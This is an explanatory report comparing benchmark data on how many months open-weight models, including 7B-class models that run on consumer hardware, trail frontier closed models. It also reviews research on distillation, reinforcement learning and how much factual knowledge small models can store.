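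In October 2026 Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2 and by then the best open model on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI. The index combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found a similar lag for open models, about seven months, on a very different test in which models answered questions about 60 photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

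### Why the answers differ

Estimates of how long open models took to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, show how much the measured lag depends on the choice of tests. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, it was well ahead of earlier models. Besides the threshold study, two analyses timed the catch-up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) averaged scores on benchmarks that were popular at the time. They ran most of the tests themselves. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) used only WeirdML.

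| Basis of comparison | First open model to catch up | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on several single benchmarks | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
| Average of popular reasoning benchmarks | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| WeirdML | none by August 2025 | more than 11 months |

All three results can be correct. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview on some mathematics and science questions, but no open model, including R1, matched it across a wider set until later, and unfamiliar programming problems took longer still. The date when "the o1 capability" spread therefore depends on which tasks are counted.

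A second source of disagreement is the date of measurement. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measures the lag on the day an open model's weights come out, against the earliest closed model that scores at least as high on a fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary from December 2026, most of his lags are between two and six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when Claude Fable 5.1 had been out for 93 days. Measured on that day, the lag was almost 50% longer, although neither model's score had changed.

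The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model arrives, then drops, so measuring it on release days gives the lowest figure. Epoch AI's daily average includes the days between open releases, which lengthens its estimate, but the 5% rule shortens it. Two groups can therefore both report a lag of "four months" and mean different things.

Developers also sometimes announce an open model before anyone can download it. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that developers now generally wait longer before publishing the weights. For example, Moonshot had already announced Kimi K3 when AISI published its cyber results, but AISI had to postpone its tests until the weights came out. A lag measured to the announcement leaves out this wait, even though people can't run the model independently until the weights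 are published.

### Is the gap widening?

The gap is probably wider than it was in early 2025, but the evidence does not show a consistent trend since then. The threshold study found that the gap grew between the release of DeepSeek-R1 and May 2026. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found a similar pattern in percentage points. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (July 2026), Mozilla found that closed models led by 8 points in January 2024, half a point in August 2024, and almost nothing in February 2025. The lead then grew to 3.3 points.

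The gap looks more likely to be growing when measured from early 2025, because it was smallest then. Mozilla's figures show that it has shrunk by more than half since January 2024. The lead in points can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI puts the frontier's progress at 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A six-month lag equals 7 points at the faster pace and 3 at the slower one.

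AISI's results, by contrast, suggest that the lag has shortened. In its internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months on cyber tasks, compared with four to seven months in July 2026. Both ranges come from the same testing programme, so comparing them is more reliable than comparing results from different groups. However, they cover only cyber skills, and the newer range is based on just two open models.

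Cloutier and colleagues go further and argue that the catch-up time halves with each generation of AI. They define three eras and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. In the first, Llama 3.1-405B caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo's release. In the second, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the third, the era of agents (models that work through long tasks with software tools), Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

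Three intervals are very little evidence for a law, and the last one depends on the choice of starting model. Cloutier and colleagues begin the third era with Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts consider it the first reliable agent. But GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and scored higher on their benchmarks, and no open model passed it until GLM-5.2, six months after its release. CAISI's overall assessment gives the same interval for the same two models. A drop from 8.5 months to six is a reduction of less than a third. Cloutier and colleagues also mention that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but that they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

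Mozilla's September 2026 report shows an even more optimistic trend. It uses time horizons from the research organisation METR, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports that Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months and found that the horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year. That projection is weak evidence about the next year because it extends short trends. Mozilla also advocates for open models.

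Raschka's release-day lags show no clear direction over a longer period. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro a few months later. Amazon's Ergo, another open model he tracks, was 175 days behind. The lags vary enough between models to hide a modest trend in either direction.

Most of the 2026 evidence fits a lag of around half a year between the best open models and the frontier, though the lag is longer on hard private tests and shorter on release days. This is good evidence that frontier capabilities quickly reach *some* downloadable model, at least on the kinds of tasks benchmarks measure.

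### How large the record-setting models are

Hardly any of the open models behind these figures would run on a home computer. The table lists open models that led their field or came close. Epoch AI gives the sizes of the Qwen3, Llama and Kimi K2 models, and *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* gives the size of GLM-5. The figure for Qwen 3.8-Max comes from @IT. The memory column covers only the weights, at the same 0.54 bytes per parameter as before.

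| Model | Total parameters | Weights at about 4 bits | Size relative to an 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 127 GB | 29 times |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 219 GB | 51 times |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 402 GB | 93 times |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 540 GB | 125 times |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 TB | 300 times |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.5 TB | 350 times |

GLM-5 is an earlier version of GLM-5.2, which CAISI and AISI tested. Kimi K2 began the series that led to Kimi K2.6. The smallest model in the table is about six times as large as the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090, the 32 GB gaming card. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI accelerators, the specialised processors used in data centres.

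The leading open models used to be smaller. In November 2023 the Chinese company 01.AI released Yi-34B, which at 4 bits fits on one large gaming card. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 117.4, above the 113.1 of Meta's Llama 2-70B, a model twice its size. Since then the best open models have grown by a factor of ten or more, so part of their success in keeping up with the frontier has come from an increase in size that is not possible for a 7B-class model.

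Small open models can trail the best open models by more than the best open models trail closed ones. In Mozilla's September report, the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index. The best open model that fits on one server trailed the best open model overall by 10 points, and the best that fits on a single GPU trailed it by 23. Meta's releases of 23 July 2024 allow a cleaner comparison, because they included different sizes of model from the same family. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Llama 3.1-405B has an ECI of 128.1 and Llama 3.1-8B has one of 118.4. That gap of almost 10 points is larger than the average gap between the best open and the best closed models.

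## How many months models of 7 to 40 billion parameters trail

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models small enough for one gaming graphics card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Most of the models behind that estimate are two to four times the size of a 7B-class model. Most 2025 lags for the 7B-class models in the same data were between 8 and 17 months. The evidence for 2026 is thinner, partly because Artificial Analysis, the main independent tester of small models, has changed its index several times since then.

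### Epoch AI's study of consumer hardware

The study covers models of up to 28 billion parameters while Nvidia's RTX 4090 was the top gaming card, and up to 40 billion after the RTX 5090 replaced it. Within those limits, Epoch AI looked for open models at or near the best performance of their time, using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that ended in February 2025, and results from Artificial Analysis. For each model it preferred scores from Artificial Analysis, then its own tests. It used developers' figures only when neither was available, because they tend to be slightly higher. It left out some potentially important models that had no usable scores.

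Epoch AI compared these models with the frontier on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis index and LM Arena. LM Arena is a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the record-setting small models against their release dates, and another to the scores of the record-setting frontier models. The average distance between the two lines is the lag:

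- Artificial Analysis index: 6.3 months
- MMLU-Pro: 7.3 months
- GPQA Diamond: 7.4 months
- LM Arena: 12.4 months

The three shorter lags are not independent, because the index at that time included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. LM Arena is the only measure without a fixed set of questions, and it gives the longest lag. This fits Epoch AI's warning that benchmark optimisation could make the "real-world" lag somewhat longer. It doesn't confirm the warning, because LM Arena's voters may also value qualities that the other tests don't measure.

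A lag of a year on LM Arena is also a smaller difference than it sounds. Frontier models were gaining 80 Elo points a year, so 12.4 months corresponds to

80 × 12.4 / 12 ≈ 83 points

An 83-point lead means voters would prefer the frontier model about 62% of the time. Small models were gaining 125 points a year, so at that pace they would need about eight months to make up the difference. On this measure, the forward-looking lag was shorter than the backward-looking one, as long as both rates held.

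The size limits are generous to small models because they assume a text of only about 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, the larger cache would leave 12.8 GiB of an RTX 5090's memory for the weights, enough for about 25 billion parameters. On an RTX 4090, the limit would be about 11 billion. Several of the record-setting small models are 32B reasoning models, which often write long answers. On these assumptions, they would not fit on either card at that length. Epoch AI notes that there are ways to shrink the cache. It also notes that people who accept slower or worse output can run models above its limits, which would modestly reduce the lag.

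7B-class models had little effect on the result. Meta's Llama 3 8B was the last of them to hold the small-model record on GPQA Diamond or MMLU-Pro, and it held both for five days in April 2024. Every later record holder in Epoch AI's table has between 14 and 33 billion parameters.

### What the same data give for 7B-class models

The table below pairs each 7B-class model with the first closed model in Epoch AI's data that scored at least as high. Each lag is the difference between the two models' release dates. Epoch AI did not publish these lags itself.

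| Model and release date | Test | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 23 July 2024 | GPQA Diamond | 26 | GPT-4 (31), 14 June 2023 or earlier | more than 13.3 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 48 | Claude 2 (49), 11 July 2023 or earlier | more than 12.4 |
| EXAONE Deep 7.8B, 19 March 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 62.6* | o1 (75), 5 December 2024 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, 28 May 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 61 | o1-mini at its high setting (62), 12 September 2024 | 8.5 |
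| | MMLU-Pro | 74 | GPT-4o (74), 13 May 2024 | 12.5 |
| MiMo RL 0530, 5 June 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 60.6* | o1-mini at its high setting (62), 12 September 2024 | 8.7 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 58.6* | Claude 3 Opus (70), 29 February 2024 | 15.2 |
| Hunyuan-7B, 4 August 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 60.1* | o1-mini at its high setting (62), 12 September 2024 | 10.7 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 57.8* | Claude 3 Opus (70), 29 February 2024 | 17.1 |

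The scores with an asterisk probably come from the models' developers (LG for EXAONE, Xiaomi for MiMo and Tencent for Hunyuan). Epoch AI does not label the source of each score, but these scores have decimals, while most of its figures for small models come from Artificial Analysis and are whole percentages.

Llama 3.1 8B scored below every closed model in the data on both tests, so the data give only a lower limit on its lag. Its 26% on GPQA Diamond is also barely better than the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the test is a poor measure of how far behind models this weak are.

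EXAONE Deep's short lag depends on a small difference in score. It scored 62.6%, just above o1-mini's 62%, so its lag is measured from o1, the first closed model in the data to score higher, which came out almost three months after o1-mini. If EXAONE Deep had scored 0.6 points lower, a difference of about one question in 198, its lag would have been 6.2 months. DeepSeek's model came out only ten weeks after EXAONE Deep and scored less than two points lower, but its lag is five months longer.

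The MMLU-Pro lags are longer and don't depend on such a narrow margin. They may even be underestimates, because the data has no MMLU-Pro score for GPT-4 Preview, from November 2023. If that model could reach 58%, Hunyuan-7B was 21 months behind instead of 17. The MMLU-Pro lags may be longer partly because small models are weaker on factual knowledge, as Mistral's comparison with Llama 2 suggested. But the gap between Hunyuan's two lags is so wide that Tencent may have measured the two scores differently, for example with and without a long chain of reasoning.

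EXAONE 4.0 32B, a larger model released on 15 July 2025, did better than Hunyuan-7B on both tests, scoring 74% on GPQA Diamond and 82% on MMLU-Pro. OpenAI's o1 had passed both scores 7.3 months earlier, almost exactly Epoch AI's average lag. Hunyuan-7B came out three weeks after EXAONE and trailed the frontier by about three months more on GPQA Diamond and ten months more on MMLU-Pro.

The few LM Arena ratings for 7B-class models suggest a longer lag. IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, from December 2024, scored 1,213 points, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1,275, so Granite was more than 18 months behind. The data include no LM Arena ratings for 7B-class models released in 2025, so the reasoning models in the table may have done better. Epoch AI was looking for record setters, so all of these models are among the stronger ones of their size, and a typical 7B-class model would trail by more.

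### Small models on the Epoch Capabilities Index

A lucky score on a single benchmark affects the ECI less. The May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's data includes ECI scores for several small models. The lags in this table are again calculated from the published scores and dates.

| Model | Released | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 119.5 | GPT-4 (126.0), March 2023 or earlier | at least 15 |
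| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 115.5 | GPT-4 (126.0), March 2023 or earlier | at least 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 131.1 | o1-preview (136.0), September 2024 | 6 |
| Magistral Small 1.1 (24B) | June 2025 | 133.2 | o1-preview (136.0), September 2024 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash (35B, 3B active) | February 2026 | 144.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (145.1), March 2025 | 11 |

The two 7B-class models trailed by more than a year, and the three larger ones by 6 to 11 months, which is close to the range Epoch AI found in 2025 with different measures. The larger models' lags grow from row to row, but three models are too few to show a trend, and they were not necessarily the best of their size when they came out. Qwen 3.5 Flash is the version Alibaba runs as a service, and it may differ slightly from the weights people can download.

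The individual lags are uncertain. The interval for Qwen 3.5 Flash runs from 141.0 to 151.4. It would be almost 15 months behind the frontier at the lower end and just over three months behind at the upper end.

Its best estimate puts Qwen 3.5 Flash almost 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading closed model at the time, but only about three points below Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot's trillion-parameter K2 series. A model that fits on an RTX 5090 was therefore much closer to the best open models than to the frontier. No comparable ECI value is available for Gemma 4 31B, which Google released in April 2026.

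### Independent scores in 2026

Artificial Analysis tested many small models on version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index in spring 2026. Its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compares the best of them with closed models. The Gemma 4 E4B score comes from Artificial Analysis' separate report on the Gemma 4 family, published the same month.

| Model | Total parameters | Index v4.0 |
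|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 (the leaders) | not published | 57 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 42 |
| GPT-5 at medium effort | not published | 42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 39 |
| GPT-5 at low effort | not published | 39 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25 billion | 31 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22 billion | about 24 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 19 |

Gemma 4 31B, released on 2 April 2026, matched GPT-5 at low effort, with a score of 39. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so Gemma was at least 7.8 months behind. The lag could be longer, because GPT-5 at low effort was weaker than the best models of its day, and an earlier closed model may already have scored 39.

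Gemma 4 E4B, the only 7B-class model in the table, trailed the frontier by more than 11 months. Qwen3-235B, an open model from 29 April 2025, scored slightly higher, with 20 points on this version of the index, and the frontier was at least that high by then. E4B was still a large improvement for its size. It nearly matched Qwen3-235B, which has 29 times as many parameters, and scored almost twice as high as Gemma 3, which had 10 points. Some other 7B-class models were stronger. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, was about 11 months behind the frontier on GPQA Diamond, judging by the score its developer reported.

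Models with the same overall score can have very different abilities. On AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and penalises made-up answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B −45, while both GPT-5 settings scored −10. Artificial Analysis attributes this gap to size and thinks that more reasoning cannot close it. The largest open Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, did better, at −30. OpenAI's larger open model also did better than its smaller one. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly and gpt-oss-20b 6.7%, against 50% for the closed GPT-5.1, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). A search engine should help a small model with such questions, but the laptop would then depend on an outside service.

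### Whether harder tests widen the gap

When Artificial Analysis replaced several older tests in version 4.0, gpt-oss-20b looked much weaker beside the leaders, although the model itself had not changed. In December 2025 it had a score of 52 on the previous version, 71% of the best model's 73. On version 4.0 it scored about 24, less than half of the leader's 50 at launch. The Decoder reported that the new version dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. Many models already did well on these tests, so removing them left more room for the strongest models to pull ahead.

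In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, which gives more weight to agent tasks. Gemma 4 31B had scored 39 on version 4.0, when the leading score was 57. On version 4.1 it scored 29, according to NeuronFeed's *Thinky releases Inkling 975B parameter open weights multimodal model*, while the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The gap grew from 18 points to 31, partly because the leading model was stronger. The new tests may also have lowered other models' scores.

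The newer indices have probably widened the gap in points to the current frontier, but they don't show that the lag in months has grown, because the frontier may also improve faster on the new tests. Small models are not uniformly weak at agent tasks either. On Artificial Analysis' separate index of agent tasks, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 and GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46. Gemma 4 31B also beat GPT-5 at low effort on a set of difficult command-line tasks, by 36% to 27%. Models of around 30 billion parameters had overtaken some settings of an eight-month-old frontier model on agent tasks but were still far behind it on facts.

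Version 5.0 followed in the autumn. Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that this version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Agent tasks make up about 60% of the total and factual knowledge 15%. The index no longer includes GPQA Diamond or MMLU-Pro, the two tests on which Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months.

On 20 November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 2 Mini, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines, a score of 20. It is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers more than once, and it scores well for its number of active parameters. Its score cannot be compared with spring results such as Gemma 4 E4B's 19, which come from a much easier version of the index. By comparison, Mistral Large 4 had 26 on version 5.0 in Raschka's data from 2 November. Measuring a lag on this version would require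 scores for older frontier models, but Artificial Analysis has retested few older models so far. Only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a total for version 5.0.

Artificial Analysis also has a Progress Index, which estimates each model's ability from the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. The late-2026 ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* shows how much small models have improved since the spring:

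- Nanbeige4.3-33B: 306
- Qwen3.8 27B at its highest reasoning setting: 303
- K2 Horizon 7B: 263
- Gemma 4 31B: 254

In a ranking of open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters, K2 Horizon 7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, is ahead of a Google model more than four times its size that was among the best small models in April. This is the strongest independent result in favour of 7B-class models because it rests on many tests rather than one. K2 Horizon 7B trails the best model in the ranking by 43 points, about as much as Qwen3.8 27B loses when its reasoning is switched off (41 points). Because the ranking excludes larger and closed models, it measures progress among small open models but not their distance to the frontier.

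### Three Gemma models on one laptop

An index can exaggerate how much models differ in routine work. In late 2026 the blogger Lasn tested three Gemma 4 models (E4B, a 12B model and the 26B A4B) on a MacBook Pro with 36 GB of memory. All three ran in 4-bit form, which is how many people would use them at home. Lasn wrote the correct answers to 138 checks in advance and marked the replies with a script.

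All three models completed 87 of the checks, which covered tool calls, extracting data from sentences, short programs, screenshots and questions about a long file:

| Model | Passed without thinking | Passed with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| E4B | 80 | 82 |
| 12B | 84 | 81 |
| 26B A4B | 84 | 80 |

The smallest model did almost as well as the largest, although their scores on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index were 19 and 31. Thinking did not reliably help. The 26B model wrote ten working functions out of ten in 51 seconds with thinking off, but only five out of ten in 14 minutes with thinking on.

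These tasks were too easy to separate the models well, since every total was above 90%. Forty of the 87 checks were fields taken from the same ten sentences, so they are not independent. A separate, harder set of 51 checks included database queries, logic, bug finding and short agent tasks. E4B passed 27 of them without thinking and 39 with it. The larger models did not attempt this set because other programs had used up too much of the laptop's memory, so the test can't show whether size matters more on harder work. Lasn did not run a closed model either. The results support using an 8B model for simple, checkable jobs, but they don't show how many months it trails the frontier.

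## What training experiments transfer to small models

On benchmarks, small models do well at routine tasks and badly at recalling facts. Training experiments can help explain why, because researchers control what a small model learns from and then test what it has gained. Most of these experiments use distillation, in which a small student model learns from a large teacher model. Methods, such as solving a mathematics problem step by step, transfer well to a 7B student, but its factual knowledge depends mostly on its size.

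### An early failure: imitating ChatGPT

By May 2023, Alpaca and Vicuna had persuaded many people that open models were about to catch up. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, May 2023) reported a controlled test of this idea. The researchers trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on ChatGPT's answers, and varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the text came from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

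About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests with definite answers, the same training did not improve the base model's scores and sometimes lowered them. These tests were MMLU (academic knowledge), HumanEval (short programs) and Natural Questions (factual questions with answers in Wikipedia). The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

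| Extra training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation of ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| Imitation on similar factual questions only | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation training lowered the 7B model's score by 7 points, while training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of the test raised it by 5 points, more than a third of the gap between the model and ChatGPT. So few pairs can't have supplied many of the test's answers. The model more likely learned from them to answer briefly and to use facts it had already stored.

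The crowd workers were impressed because style transfers quickly. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. ChatGPT itself, asked again, used one 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged LLaMA's tone authoritative in 57% of answers before training and 98% afterwards. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning algorithm in much the same layout as ChatGPT but got the content completely wrong.

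Gudibande and colleagues attributed the failure to the small amount of imitation data. A base model learns from perhaps a thousand times as much text as they used for imitation, so imitation training mainly changes how the model presents what it already knows. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. They also warned that training a model to repeat answers it has no basis for may teach it to guess.

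However, they tested only a simple form of distillation. The student models were trained on chat replies that nobody had checked for correctness, and their base models were weak by the standards of a year later.

### How distillation works

Distillation for reasoning usually has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, preferably ones with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises.
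2. The teacher answers each prompt, often several times, and writes out its reasoning.
3. The developer discards answers that are wrong or hard to read, a filter known as rejection sampling.
4. The student trains on the remaining text by learning to predict each token from the ones before it.

DeepSeek applied this filter while building R1, its large reasoning model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek selected the best outputs and mixed them with examples that needed no reasoning, for a total of about 800,000 examples.

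In the last step, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at each position is −ln q, where q is the probability it assigned to the token the teacher wrote. The loss is 0.69 when q is 50% and 0.11 when q is 90%. The training software adjusts the student's weights a little at a time to lower the average loss.

A variant uses the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. The loss at each position becomes

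loss = −Σ p(a) ln q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a sentence begins "The doctor prescribed an" and the teacher gives 70% to "antibiotic", 25% to "ointment" and 5% to "umbrella". Ordinary training shows the student only one of these words. Matching the probabilities also shows it that "ointment" is a reasonable alternative and "umbrella" a poor one, so it learns more from the same sentence.

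Closed-model services typically don't provide these probabilities, so outsiders have to work from the text, if the developer allows it.

### A 7B model that learned to reason

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 together with six smaller models that it had trained on the 800,000 samples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the smaller models received only supervised training. The table gives percentage scores for three of them and for two leading closed models of 2024. In the "vote" column, each model answered every AIME problem 64 times and was scored on its most common answer.

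| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, vote | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 26.7 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Distilled 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The 7B student solved six times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. It may have seen some of the questions in training, because AIME 2024 had been online for almost a year, but the lead is too large to dismiss. The result shows that a small model can learn to solve mathematics problems from a large one if it sees enough checked reasoning, which overturns the 2023 result for mathematics. It also fits the finding that narrow imitation works better than broad imitation, since DeepSeek's samples were mostly reasoning and its 7B student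 started from a Qwen model that already specialised in mathematics.

Other abilities transferred less well. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the 7B student matched GPT-4o and scored 16 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although neither closed model wrote out long reasoning before answering. The lead of the 32B student, trained on the same samples, over the 7B student ranged from 1.5 points on MATH, where both were near full marks, to 13 on GPQA Diamond and almost 20 on LiveCodeBench's programming problems.

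With voting over 64 attempts per problem, the 7B student matched the 32B student on AIME. It could solve about as many problems, but each attempt was less likely to succeed. Voting is easy on AIME because every answer is a whole number, so a program can count identical answers. But it takes 64 times as much computation as a single attempt, and there is no simple way to vote among 64 different essays or 64 attempts to repair a large program.

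### Learning without a teacher

A small model can also learn by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems itself and a program rewards correct answers. DeepSeek compared this with distillation on a 32B model, several times the size of a 7B model. After more than 10,000 training steps, the reinforcement-learning version scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. The distilled version scored 72.6% and 62.1%.

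DeepSeek's results at 7B were mixed. Early in R1's development, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a 7B dense model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model. Neither made meaningful progress on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But after about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, one of Qwen's 7B mathematics models reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own chat version. On AIME 2025, it scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for the chat version. Qwen released the base model months before AIME 2025 took place, so familiarity with the questions cannot explain that improvement.

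A 7B model can therefore discover some reasoning methods on its own. The model still scored far below the distilled 7B model's 55.5%. However, the two started from different generations of Qwen, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of distillation alone. If distillation is the main way for small models to acquire new reasoning skills, somebody has to build the large model first. DeepSeek similarly concluded that going beyond today's abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

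### When the teacher is too strong

A small model can learn less from a more advanced teacher model than from a weaker one. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They trained each model once on long reasoning with many checks and changes of direction, and once on short, direct solutions. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests.

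| Student | After long reasoning | After short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

In this study, "small" means 3 billion parameters or fewer. The 7B and 8B students did slightly better with long reasoning, but they gained much less than the 32B student. Their gains are also uncertain. One extra correct answer on the 30-problem AIME raises a model's five-test average by 0.7 points, so two or three problems could account for the 7B student's whole gain.

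The difficulty at smaller sizes may come partly from the amount and type of training. DeepSeek's 1.5B student learned from about a hundred times as many samples, a mixture of reasoning and other examples, and reached 83.9% on MATH. Li and colleagues found that long reasoning caused fewer problems for a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics than for a general one. They suspect that students need some knowledge of a subject before they can learn from an expert in it. They also raised the 3B Qwen student's score to 45.9 by mixing one part long reasoning with four parts short solutions, which worked better than either kind alone.

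Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the same question at a more basic level, with students that learned to match the teacher's probabilities on web text. The group, mostly at Apple, used models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. It measured them by cross-entropy, which is the average of the loss −ln q on text, so lower is better. For a model that trains without a teacher, cross-entropy follows the formula

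L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of language that nobody could predict. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fit to their training runs. As D grows, B/D^β shrinks towards zero, but A/N^α stays the same. A model of a given size therefore has a floor that more data can't lower.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation doesn't raise the best performance a small model can reach either, because ordinary training always catches up given enough data or computation. Distillation is more efficient up to a point that depends on the student's size, provided that a suitable teacher already exists or will have other uses. They also observed a "capacity gap", in which improving the teacher beyond a certain level made the student worse because the student could no longer imitate it well.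 A better frontier model will therefore not automatically produce a better 7B model, although a developer can choose an intermediate teacher.

These findings apply to predicting web text, which is plentiful. Long, checked solutions to hard problems are rare on the web, so a teacher may supply reasoning data that a student could hardly get otherwise. That would explain how DeepSeek's students improved so much without contradicting the formula.

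### How many facts fit in 7 billion parameters

A model can use one method to solve many equations, but knowing when one bridge opened doesn't help it date another, so to answer from memory it has to store each such fact separately. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models can store by training them on biographies of invented people. They generated the facts at random, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained and could rule out guessing from general knowledge.

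Each invented person has a birth date (one of 67,200), a birth city (200), a university (300), a subject (100), an employer (263) and one of two pronouns. The number of bits needed for a choice among n equally likely options is log₂ n, which gives, in the same order:

16.0 + 7.6 + 8.2 + 6.6 + 8.0 + 1 ≈ 48 bits per person

After about 1,000 encounters with each fact in training, models of many sizes and designs could store about 2 bits per parameter. For a 7B model:

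- 7 billion × 2 bits = 14 billion bits
- 14 billion ÷ 8 = 1.75 billion bytes, or 1.75 GB

That is enough for about 290 million of these people, not counting their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that it is also more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. So the limit alone doesn't explain why 7B models miss so many facts.

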